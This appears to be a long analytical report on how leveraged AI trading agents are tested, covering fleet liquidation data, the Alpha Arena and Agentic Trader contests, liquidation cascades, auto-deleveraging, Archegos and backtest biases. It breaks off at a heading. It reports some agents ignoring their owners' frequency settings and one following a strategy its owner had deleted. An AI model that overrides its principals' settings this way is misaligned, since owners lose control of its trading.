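The fleet's 205 liquidations caused 74% of its gross losses. If about 59% of all positions lost money, as in a sample from August, the average liquidation lost roughly 50 times as much as the average losing trade that did not end in liquidation.

A single liquidation did not necessarily ruin an agent, because DXAP isolates the margin of each position. At 5 times leverage, a $5,000 position is backed by $1,000 of margin, a tenth of the starting balance. An agent trading this way would need a series of liquidations to empty its account, so a tester should count liquidations per account as well as per position.

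Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum of 5. This configuration accounted for only about 11% of positions, but roughly 18% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all others. The positions belonged to 70 agents, so one reckless user can't explain the result. Momentum agents with the slider at 4 or below opened 411 positions and had no liquidations.

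Users chose these settings, so the comparison does not prove that moving the slider to 5 causes liquidations. People who want constant trading may also ask for high leverage in their written strategy. The 18% rate suggests they do, since it is far above the daily chance of about 1% calculated earlier for a position with 5 times leverage in DXAP's simulator. A tester could isolate the slider's effect by running copies of one agent that differ only in that setting.

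Asking agents to think about liquidation did not help. The DXAP team tried prompts that required the model to calculate how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of their decisions to open a position, but took positions of the same size. Of those positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

Barton and colleagues think that stating the distance to liquidation is a sign of aggressive intent. That seems likely, since an agent with a distant liquidation price has little reason to mention it. The figures show that a line like "liquidation is 6% away" in an agent's log isn't evidence of caution, but not that the calculation made agents more reckless.

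### An automatic stop and target

A mechanical rule worked better than the prompts. Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own exits with a rule that attaches orders to every new position to close it after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, with an uncertainty range (95% or similar) of 0.21 to 0.57.

About 60% of the gain came from preventing liquidations. The rest came from ordinary positions on which the agents had failed to lock in profits. Forty-three percent of positions were up at least 3% at some point within a day of opening, and about half of those still closed at a loss.

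Wider stops made the average result 0.69 percentage points worse in the most volatile quarter of the positions, where one might expect them to help by keeping an ordinary swing from closing the position.

DXAP's simulator has no slippage, which makes any rule that relies on stops look better than it would in a real market. But Barton and colleagues expect liquidations under real margin rules to come earlier and cost more, which would make an early exit more valuable than the simulator shows. It is unclear which error is larger.

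None of the 16 exit rules tried made the fleet profitable. Its trades had lost $217,000 by late July and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In a four-day comparison in August, the agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on Hyperliquid.

Differences between groups of agents on the platform can be misleading. Two sets of agents with identical prompts ended up about $3,500 apart by chance. The researchers withdrew two earlier claims that a particular group was profitable after finding that it had traded on different days from the others.

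### Six models with real money

Each of the six models had $10,000 in the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena, which ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1 allowed leverage because it is the usual way to trade on Hyperliquid, produces results sooner, and tests a model's discipline. The leverage limit was 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

Four of the six models lost money, but reports differ on how much. The table compares the balances implied by Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* with those in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

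| Model | Final balance, Protos | Final balance, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog attributes its balances to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but adds that the contest's website showed worse figures. The balances from Protos are probably the final ones. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports, citing the organisers, that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, and only the lower balance reported for GPT-5 is consistent with that loss.

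The two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, also had severe drawdowns. By 27 October, both had at least doubled their money. Qwen then lost at least 39% of its peak value in about a week. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point, according to ForkLog, so its account fell by at least 54% before it finished second. In a cash account, either model could have doubled its money in nine days only if the coins had doubled in price.

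Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, written before the season ended, reports that GPT-5 was down 75%. If so, it must have gained almost 50% from that point to reach its final balance. No account reached zero, but the season lasted only 17 days.

Account data published by Nof1 show that just before Claude's bitcoin trade closed, it held about $91,200 of bitcoin, ether and XRP, 7.4 times its account value of $12,296. All three positions were bets on rising prices. The exchange would have liquidated the ether position after a 5% fall, the bitcoin position after 6% and the XRP position after 16%. If all three coins had fallen 16% before any stop could execute, Claude would have kept only its spare cash of about $4,300, a loss of 65%.

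Fees provide a rough estimate of the size of other models' positions. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, and Sina reports that it made only 43 trades, which works out to about $38 per trade. Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades, or less than $6 per trade. If each trade consisted of opening and closing a position at Hyperliquid's basic fee of 0.045%, Qwen's average position was around $43,000 and Gemini's around $6,000. The dollar amounts depend on that assumption, but the ratio of about seven to one should hold if both models paid similar rates.

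### Could random trading have done as well?

When Qwen and DeepSeek were at their peak, *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated traders that bought and sold the same six coins at random, with leverage and trade counts similar to the models'. About 10% of them did as well as the best model.

The comparison is even weaker evidence of skill than the 10% suggests, because six models were competing. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because models that trade the same coins tend to win and lose together. But Ross made the comparison when the leaders were near their highest point, which made the models look better.

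Prices then turned and the leaders lost most of their gains. Ross concludes from the final results that no model did better than random trading. But the models may still have some skill, because 17 days of leveraged trading produce so much random variation that only a very large edge would stand out.

Detecting skill matters less in a safety test. If random trading at this leverage doubles an account in nine days in one run out of ten, it will also produce very large losses in a fair share of runs. The drawdowns are therefore what would be expected from an agent using this much leverage without a large edge. A tester who sees a high return in such a test should check the leverage before crediting the agent with skill.

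### Four sets of rules for the same models

Alpha Arena's Season 1.5 started in November 2025 and came closer to a controlled experiment. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares, and each model had a separate $10,000 account in each of four modes. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes them as follows:

- New Baseline gave the models market news, a memory and the chance to revise their own approach.
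- Monk Mode told them to focus on preserving capital and managing risk.
- Situational Awareness showed them their rank and their rivals' results.
- Max Leverage required high leverage in every trade.

Sina describes the last mode differently, as one that lifted the limit on leverage. Testers could then see whether a model chooses to use leverage, whereas if leverage is compulsory they can see only how the model handles it.

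Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money, according to Sina. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.59% in Situational Awareness mode and 12.11% across all four modes. If 12.11% is a simple average, Grok's average gain in the other three modes was less than 5%.

Neither outlet gives final results for each mode, so it is unclear whether Monk Mode protected the accounts or Max Leverage emptied them. ForkLog does report figures for the first day of Max Leverage, when Gemini's account had reached $11,743 and DeepSeek's was down more than $1,000. The gap shows how fast leverage separates accounts, but it doesn't reliably indicate how either model finished.

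Each combination of model and mode had only one account, so even complete results would leave doubt about the effect of the mode. If a model lost 20% in Monk Mode and 50% in Max Leverage, chance could account for much of the gap. With several accounts per combination, a tester could compare the gap between modes with the variation among accounts with the same model and mode.

Sina also reports that the research group Flat Circle tracks 11 such contests, and that the median model made money in only two. A second full season of Alpha Arena had not begun by late November 2026.

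### Currency trading in Hong Kong

The University of Hong Kong's business school began a longer test, Agentic Trader, in April 2026. Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded major currencies, a stock index and precious metals at live prices for six weeks, according to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). All ten had the same tools and leverage settings, and the researchers did not prescribe a strategy.

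Returns ranged from a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek V3.2 to a 9.9% gain for Qwen3.5 Plus, though the announcement elsewhere says Kimi K2.5 had the strongest return. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns. Kimi managed its risk more carefully and was among the three most profitable models. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and finished close to where it started.

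Leverage multiplies losses, so some link between leverage and drawdown is inevitable. Models with identical leverage settings chose very different amounts of leverage, which is the more informative finding.

The results do not isolate the effect of leverage on returns, because the models also differed in how much they traded. DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 each made more than 1,000 trades, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost a substantial amount. Kimi and Qwen made between 500 and 800. A tester could separate the two effects by dividing each day's return by the leverage the model used that day and recalculating the drawdowns. If DeepSeek's drawdown were still the largest, its choice of trades would be partly responsible.

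### What came from the model and what from its instructions

DXAP provides a lot of evidence about settings but almost none about differences between models, because 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July ran on Qwen3.7-plus. Leverage was about 0.4 higher with each step up the risk slider. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage across positions.

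That 60% covers everything that stays the same about an agent, including its sliders, its written strategy and its schedule. Users therefore set most of the leverage, directly or indirectly. But the model failed to reduce leverage when a coin became more volatile. Because one model dominated the fleet, the data can't show whether another model would have done so.

In Alpha Arena, by contrast, all six models received the same instructions, so differences between them came from the models or from luck. In trial runs before the season, Nof1 found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's. Luck is unlikely to explain this difference, because it persisted over several runs.

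The instructions still shaped that difference. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees consumed their small gains. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage, encouraging fewer and larger positions, and telling the models to size each position according to their confidence in it. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, though these reports had no apparent connection to trading results. An overconfident model bets more under this rule. If the rule had ignored confidence, the two models might have taken positions of similar size.

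Evidence from the DXAP team suggests that the choice of model affects the consistency of trades more than their quality. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In another test, the models had to trade and saw each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of situations, and the two Qwen models changed theirs in 90 to 95%. A tester who replays a situation once therefore learns little about what such an agent will do next time.

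Settings do not always limit an agent as their names suggest. On DXAP, agents whose written strategy called for frequent trading often ignored a low setting on the frequency slider. On DX Terminal Pro, an earlier platform from the same team, the slider overrode the strategy. Deleting an instruction may not stop an agent from following it, either. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

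Testers who judge the safety of a leveraged agent therefore have to specify its model, prompt and settings. If users can change the settings after the test, the test should include the most aggressive combination they can select. The average liquidation rate over DXAP's configurations was 3.2%, but the rate for momentum agents with the frequency slider at 5 was about 18%.

### What a cash-only sandbox would have missed

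Agents can do serious damage without borrowing, so tests with cash accounts can reveal some of it. In February and March 2026, agents traded real money in 3,505 accounts on DX Terminal Pro. They could buy or sell 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies with little behind them except popularity, and paid a 2.3% fee on each trade. After three weeks, the median account had lost about half its value, and only 16% of accounts had made a profit.

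Those agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 accounts bought the same token within an hour. A cash-only sandbox with realistic fees could reproduce the cost of frequent trading, and one that runs many agents together could reproduce the crowding.

The behaviors in the next table depend on borrowing, short selling or margin, so a cash account would have hidden them.

| Behavior | Where it appeared | What a cash account would have shown |
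|---|---|---|
| Keeping the same leverage as volatility rose | DXAP | No leverage to adjust |
| Stating the distance to liquidation, then taking a position of the usual size | DXAP | No liquidation price to state |
| Holding a losing position until liquidation | DXAP | A loss that a later rise in price could reverse |
| Holding positions worth 7.4 times the account | Alpha Arena (Claude) | Orders rejected for lack of cash |
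| Doubling the account in nine days, then losing most of the gain | Alpha Arena (Qwen and DeepSeek) | Gains and losses no larger than the coins' own |
| Betting frequently on falling prices | Alpha Arena (Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini) | No such trades |
| Choosing very different leverage under identical settings | Agentic Trader | At most, different amounts left in cash |

In trial runs for Alpha Arena, the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and some models responded inconsistently or could not decide what to do. Nof1 fixed the problem by defining the terms. The two amounts are equal in an account without margin, so the ambiguity would have been harmless until the agent moved to an account that could borrow.

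The DXAP agents tended to take larger positions in more volatile coins. This tendency would also show up in a cash account, so a tester with a cash-only sandbox can check for it before agents are allowed to borrow, by comparing the dollar value of each purchase with the asset's recent volatility.

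## Simulating forced selling and default by others

A simulator can exactly apply an exchange's margin rules to the agent's own account and still leave out every other account. In a crash, forced sales by other customers push the price down further, and the agent can end up covering their unpaid losses.

### From one large sale to an empty reserve

Suppose a coin trades at $100 and the exchange requires a maintenance margin of 5%. Three customers bought at $100 with isolated margin. Customer A holds 5,000 units at 10 times leverage, B holds 6,000 at 8 times, and C holds 10,000 at 5 times. By the liquidation formula, the exchange closes their positions at $94.74, $92.11 and $84.21.

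The exchange has to find buyers for whatever it liquidates. In the simple model that Sepper uses, every unit sold lowers the price by a fixed amount λ, so:

average sale price = price before the sale − (λ/2) × units sold

Let λ be $0.001, so selling 1,000 units lowers the price by $1. Assume that no new buyers arrive and that the exchange finishes one sale before it starts the next. The exchange has a reserve of $17,000, usually called an insurance fund, for losses that exceed a customer's margin. An investor with no connection to A, B or C now sells 6,000 units.

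| Seller | Units sold | Average price | Price after the sale | Price at which the margin runs out | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 6,000 | $97.00 | $94 | – | $17,000 |
| A | 5,000 | $91.50 | $89 | $90.00 | $17,000 |
| B | 6,000 | $86.00 | $83 | $87.50 | $8,000 |
| C (first 8,000 units) | 8,000 | $79.00 | $75 | $80.00 | $0 |

A's liquidation works as intended and leaves A with $7,500. B's position sells for $1.50 a unit less than the price at which B's margin runs out, so the reserve has to pay $9,000. Losses on C's position use up the reserve's other $8,000 while 2,000 units are still unsold. Selling those in the market would add $12,000 of losses that nobody is left to cover.

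On a perpetual future, whatever C loses, other traders gain. Trader D sold 2,000 units short at $100 and is $50,000 ahead with the price at $75. If the exchange can't collect from C, it can't pay D in full. Most exchanges therefore use auto-deleveraging, the forced closing of profitable positions when losing traders cannot cover their losses. The exchange closes D's position against C's last 2,000 units at $80, the price at which C's margin runs out. D receives $40,000 instead of $50,000 and no longer has a position.

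The investor's sale lowered the price by 6%, but the whole chain lowered it by 25%. An agent with $1,000 and 4 times leverage has a liquidation price of $78.95, so it would easily have survived the first sale alone, but the chain liquidates it and leaves it with at most $158.

The result depends heavily on λ, which rises when buyers withdraw. Sepper found that the orders waiting on Hyperliquid within 1% of the current price fell by 75% in the 36 hours before the crash of 10 October 2025. With a quarter of the usual orders, λ in the example would be four times as high, and the investor's sale alone would push the price down to $76, below all three liquidation prices.

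### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, trades made during the test don't affect the recorded prices. If the record shows a fall to $94 and a recovery, the simulator liquidates customer A near $94 and the price then recovers as recorded. This makes little difference for one agent with $1,000, whose orders are too small to move a large market. It becomes a serious problem if thousands of customers run the same agent, because in a replay they can all sell at a price that only the first few would get in a real market.

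A replay of an actual crash includes the price falls that forced selling caused that day, but only for the amount of borrowing that existed then. It also credits the agent with every dollar it wins. An agent that bets on falling prices looks especially good as a result, because it keeps its position all the way down. On the real exchange, auto-deleveraging might have closed that position halfway.

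Price data are also a poor guide to how large the forced sales were. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025, inferred the liquidations from changes in open positions and trading, because Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) instead used Hyperliquid's log of individual trades, but that log begins on 25 May 2025 and covers only the last of the seven crashes. A developer who wants to calibrate a simulated chain on measured liquidations therefore has one good example.

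### How margin calls create extreme falls

Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009) built a small artificial market in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* to study how borrowing affects prices. The market has one asset, which all traders value at the same fixed amount. Noise traders buy and sell almost at random. Ten funds buy when the price is below that value and buy more as the price falls, some more aggressively than others. A bank lends to the funds without interest, up to a maximum leverage. A fund that exceeds the maximum gets a margin call and must sell until it is back within the limit.

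The size of that sale follows from the definition of leverage. Suppose a fund has W dollars of its own and holds λ times as much of the asset, where λ is now the maximum leverage. If the price falls by a fraction x, the holding shrinks to λW(1 − x) and the fund's own money to W(1 − λx). The bank allows only λ times the latter, so:

forced sale = λ × (λ − 1) × W × x

If three funds each have $100 of their own money and prices fall 1%, the fund that doesn't borrow sells nothing. The fund with 2 times leverage has to sell $2 worth of assets, and the one with 10 times leverage has to sell $90 worth, about 9% of its holdings. The sale lowers the price again and leads to the next margin call.

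When the funds could not borrow, price changes stayed close to a normal distribution. At a maximum leverage of 10, extreme falls became far more common. The chance of a fall larger than R shrank roughly in proportion to R^−2.5, so a fall twice as large was only about six times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a fall of eight standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one of four. All the largest falls happened when at least one fund was at its leverage limit. The random trading that set off the crashes was no heavier than usual.

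A sandbox that draws price changes from a normal distribution resembles a market where nobody borrows, even if the agent itself can borrow. Such a sandbox will make high leverage look much safer than it is.

Two more results from Thurner and colleagues matter for ranking agents and setting their limits. When nine funds had a maximum leverage of 3 and a tenth was allowed more, the tenth earned more and attracted more money. Ranking funds by return between crashes would therefore put the most fragile ones first. Thurner and colleagues also had the bank lower its leverage limit whenever volatility rose. Cutting leverage in a volatile market is sensible for a single account, and the agents on the DXAP platform failed to do it. But when the bank applied the rule to every fund, more of them defaulted, at least when maximum leverage was between 7 and 15, because they all had to sell at once.

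In the model's highly simplified market, funds only bet on rising prices, and the bank absorbs every default and keeps lending, so winners are always paid. Thurner and colleagues point out that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and a failed fund handed its shares to a bank that kept them.

### Four hundred agents in one market

The funds in that model follow a formula, which Wang and Saxena replaced with decisions measured from GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each AI model 108 market situations, three times each. In every situation, the AI model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. The situations differed in the price change over the last five minutes, from −6% to +6%, and in whether the position was new or already down 3%.

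Without any news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall when its position was new, but sold in up to a third of cases when the position was losing money.

The simulated market runs for one hour in steps of one second and has a single stock, worth $100 a share. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much when the market is volatile. Every simulated agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading system takes. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model, and when it sells, it sells all its shares in one order. The agents do not borrow, and the market has no margin calls.

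A large outside seller then sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, a sale meant to resemble the American flash crash of 2010. The table shows the deepest fall, averaged over 50 runs.

| Agents in the market | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 400 using Luna's decisions | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini's decisions | 10.8% |
| 200 using DeepSeek's decisions | 13.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek's decisions | 17.3% |
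| 800 using DeepSeek's decisions | 23.7% |

In separate runs, false news also led the agents to crash the market.

The 9.2% follows almost directly from the assumption that value traders absorb the outside seller's roughly 733 shares a second when the price is $9.17 too low. With half as many value traders, the crash is 18.4% deep without agents and 31.6% deep with 400 DeepSeek agents. The 17.3% is therefore not a forecast for a real share. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since the agents deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 versions of the market that Wang and Saxena tried. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash was much deeper, at 35.9%.

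That difference can determine whether an account that borrows is liquidated. With 5 times leverage and a 5% maintenance rate, an exchange liquidates a long position after the price falls 15.8%. The position would survive the crash without agents but not the crash with 400 agents. The simulation does not include the additional selling that this liquidation would cause.

Wang and Saxena tested two controls that operate independently of the language model. An automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A hard limit caps each position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Either control alone brought the crash with 400 agents back to 9.2%. But the halt also interrupted agents in calm markets, on average 0.6 times per hour for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for the Gemini agents.

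The hard limit worked because it stopped the agents without selling their shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered more agents' stops. Automatic stops improved the agents' results on DXAP, but that calculation assumed the stops did not affect prices, so a stop that helps one agent in a replay may hurt when many agents use it.

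Halting may also protect a leveraged agent less well. The simulated agents own their shares outright and can wait for the price to recover. An agent with a margin loan can't, because the broker may liquidate its position while the halt prevents the agent from reducing it. A developer who adds these controls to a leveraged agent should test them with margin, and decide beforehand whether the halt still permits orders that shrink a position.

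### Auto-deleveraging on 10 October 2025

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) traces autodeleveraging to the crypto exchange Huobi, which introduced it in 2015. A year later, BitMEX began ranking profitable traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage and closing the highest-ranked positions first. Exchanges that handle well over 95% of perpetual futures trading now use this kind of ranking. An agent with a 30% profit at 5 times leverage scores 150 and loses its position before one with a 50% profit at 2 times leverage, which scores 100. High leverage therefore increases an agent's risk of losing its position even when its bets succeed, but an agent earns no credit in a replay for avoiding this risk.

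The largest use of auto-deleveraging so far followed President Trump's announcement of new tariffs on China on 10 October 2025. Traders lost a record $19 billion in positions, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto's Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025), which attributes the scale to leverage, automatic sales and a lack of buyers at that hour. Both Binance and Hyperliquid closed winning positions. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that, of the two, only Hyperliquid publishes enough data for outsiders to reconstruct its decisions.

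*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions that Hyperliquid closed in this way at $2.047 billion across 75 coins, concentrated in about five minutes. Chitra counts $2.1 billion over 12 minutes. The exchange's log contains 34,983 such closures affecting 19,337 accounts, an average of roughly $109,000 per account.

The unpaid losses that led to this were much smaller. Chitra estimates that losing traders fell about $100.1 million short. Sepper puts the exchange's reserve before the crash at about $25 million, enough to cover a quarter of that shortfall. Sepper gives a higher figure for the shortfall, but it comes from a version of Chitra's paper that Chitra has since corrected. Chitra also estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more from the winners' profits than it needed to cover the shortfall, so a tester who takes only the exact shortfall from winning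 positions would be too lenient.

### A hedge that loses its winning side

A trader who loses some profit to auto-deleveraging still has a profit. Auto-deleveraging can do far more damage to a hedged trader, who holds one position to offset another.

Suppose an agent has $4,000 in a cross-margin account with a 5% maintenance rate. It expects coin X to do slightly better than coin Y, so it buys 200 units of X and sells 200 units of Y short, both at $100. The positions add up to ten times its money, but if both coins fall by the same amount, the gain on Y covers the loss on X. When both reach $90, the agent has lost $2,000 on X and gained $2,000 on Y. The exchange then closes the short position in Y at the market price. The agent receives its full gain and still has $4,000, but it also holds $18,000 of X with no short position to offset it.

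| Price of both coins | Account if both positions stay open | Account if the exchange closes the short at $90 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $90 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $80 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $73.68 | $4,000 | $737, and liquidation begins |

The agent may lose 82% of its money even though both coins moved together, as its hedge required. This happened to real traders in October 2025. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* says that some of the best-hedged short sellers had their positions reduced or closed. BitMEX reported that the same happened to market makers, firms that earn money by always offering to buy and sell. According to The Defiant, exchanges closed parts of these firms' balanced positions, which left them exposed as prices kept falling.

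The agent can limit the damage by selling X as soon as the short disappears. But an agent that decides every four minutes would have had one or two chances to do so during Hyperliquid's five-minute window. It would also have to detect that a position it never closed is gone. An agent that relies on its own notes about its trades, instead of rereading the account before each decision, may keep acting as if it were hedged.

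### Archegos and borrowing that no single bank could see

Traders in ordinary shares can cause the same chain of events. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, made large bets on a few companies through swaps. In these swaps, a bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss, and the client posts only margin. *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which Credit Suisse commissioned after losing about $5.5 billion, describes how the arrangement failed.

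In 2019 Credit Suisse lowered the margin on Archegos's new swaps from about 20% to 7.5%. The margin stayed fixed in dollars while the shares rose, so by September 2020 it averaged 5.9% of the swaps' value. Archegos had also borrowed from several other banks to hold similar positions. Credit Suisse's analysts knew about these positions but not their size. In February 2021 one analyst warned that if the other banks also raised their margins, Archegos might be forced to liquidate. That month Archegos told Credit Suisse it had $6.6 billion in spare cash and excess margin elsewhere.

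On 22 March 2021, shares in the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, fell 6.7% and kept falling. Two days later, another large holding, Tencent Music, lost about 20%. On 25 March, Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion. Archegos replied that margin calls from its other banks had already used up its cash. That evening it told its lenders that it had $120 billion in positions and $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left, which meant leverage of 12 to 13.

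Archegos asked the banks to hold off while it sold slowly. They refused, and the next day they began selling the same shares. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Credit Suisse's losses were partly due to its own decisions. In February, its staff had calculated that Archegos would have had to post another $3 billion under the bank's stricter rules for ordinary margin loans. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion of margin that exceeded its requirements.

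Each of Archegos's lenders could rely on the same spare cash, but Archegos could spend it only once. Of the details in the case, this is the most likely to recur in a test of an AI agent. Suppose an agent trades the same share through three brokers and its owner has $3,000 in reserve. If the tester simulates the three accounts separately, each can meet a $2,000 margin call from that reserve. But when the share falls, all three calls arrive together, and the agent can pay only one in full. The tester needs to run the accounts together with one shared reserve and calculate leverage for the owner's money as a whole.

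Archegos also shows that an agent that hasn't borrowed can lose money because of someone else's borrowing. ViacomCBS shares fell in March 2021 as banks sold Archegos's holdings, which hurt even investors who owned the shares outright.

### Adding these events to a test

The simplest method is to keep the replayed prices and insert a few events by hand:

- Deepen a recorded fall by another 10% before the recovery, and execute the agent's stops and liquidations at the worst price.
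- Close the agent's most profitable leveraged position without warning.
- Send margin calls from every broker on the same day.
- Block withdrawals from one exchange and write off part of the balance. Customers of the exchange FTX faced this kind of loss in 2022, after it had used their collateral for other purposes, as Chitra notes.

All four events need only small changes to a working margin simulator, probably a few days of work. The tester can compare each run with an identical one without the event, and count how many decisions the agent makes before it responds. Hand-written events support a conditional claim, such as "if the exchange closes the winning half of a hedge, the account keeps at least half its value". They can't show how likely the event is, or whether the agent's own sales would make it worse.

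To include forced selling and default by others, the tester has to simulate the other traders. The chain with customers A, B and C is a minimal version. A more realistic one needs hundreds of accounts with plausible leverage, a model of how sales move the price, margin rules that apply to everyone, a reserve, and a ranking for auto-deleveraging. The tester then adds the agent, along with as many copies of it as customers are likely to run. Asking a language model for every copy's decisions gets expensive. Wang and Saxena made 10,003 calls for only 15 short runs of this kind, and otherwise used the probabilities they had measured.

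Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) show how much work one part of this can take in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*. They collected data on 66 sudden falls in bitcoin futures, recorded every tenth of a second, and built a market with 100 simulated traders of four types. A language model used the data to suggest how each type would behave. The market crashed in 17.6% of 500 runs, compared with 0.8% when the traders' behavior came from broad random ranges.

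The assumed behavior of the other traders changed the crash rate by a factor of 22. Pham and colleagues calculated that less leverage would lower the rate from 17.6% to 13.6%. However, they measured leverage indirectly, from how fast the price moved, and they limit their conclusions to the simulator. A tester who wants to simulate forced selling still has to add margin accounts.

| | Events inserted into a replay | Simulated market with other traders |
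|---|---|---|
| Effort | Days | Probably months |
| Data needed | Recorded prices | Prices, waiting orders, and other traders' positions and leverage |
| Do the agent's sales move the price? | No | Yes |
| Who decides when a default happens? | The tester | It follows from the simulated losses |
| Main weakness | Says nothing about how often the event occurs | The crash rate depends on guesses about other traders |

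For one small account, the inserted events are usually enough, because its sales would not move the market. A company that plans to give the same agent to thousands of customers also needs the simulated market. It can check the simulation against Hyperliquid's records of 10 October. Given similar positions and a similar first shock, the simulation should produce about $100 million in unpaid losses and about $2 billion in closed winning positions. A simulation that can't reproduce this crash is not ready to support a safety verdict, though reproducing it doesn't validate the simulation for the next one.

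## How backtests hide ruin

A simulator with realistic margin rules still needs prices, and most testers use historical ones. Critics usually fault backtests for exaggerating profit, but the errors that do this can also remove the days on which an agent would have lost everything. An error that barely changes the average return may remove all of those days.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, judged whether each of 18 studies had documented enough for a reader to assess each of six threats of this kind, making 108 judgments in total.

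| Threat | Studies it applied to | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information dated too early | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model's memory of the period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading and holding costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of configuration, and repeat runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Range of market conditions | 14 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 | 2 |

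The last row is uncertain because the review's text names four studies that met the standard, but its table lists six. The grades cover what the studies reported, not how wrong their results were. Xu and colleagues also chose the studies by hand, so the counts do not describe the whole field.

### News from after the close

Suppose a company reports terrible results at 16:05, five minutes after the American market closes, and its shares open 20% lower the next morning. An agent holding $50,000 of the shares, with $10,000 of its own money and $40,000 borrowed, has nothing left. But many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so the agent sees the 16:05 headline and can still sell at the 16:00 price, avoiding the loss.

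*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* introduces a benchmark, rta-bench-1, that shows each headline only after the minute it was published and executes orders at the next day's open. The paper tested a simple rule on 2026 data, buying after good earnings news and selling short after bad. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at the close, but lost 0.07% with the benchmark's timing. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close, where the result fell from a gain of 1.03% per trade to a loss of 0.08%.

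Most of that error seems to come from the price at which the trade executes. When two models received the evening's headlines early but still had to trade at the next open, their returns did not measurably improve, and their maximum drawdown was 2 percentage points deeper. A tester who can fix only one thing should make sure that every order executes after the information it is based on becomes available.

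Statistical tests do not catch look-ahead bias. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and passed every test for lucky results. A strategy like this exits the market before nearly every fall, so almost any leverage would look safe in a simulator.

A better check replays the agent's recorded answers through copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, information from the future has leaked into the test. On rta-bench-1, this check caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days when the agent made a decision. When the days were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs, because the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day.

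### Models that remember the crash

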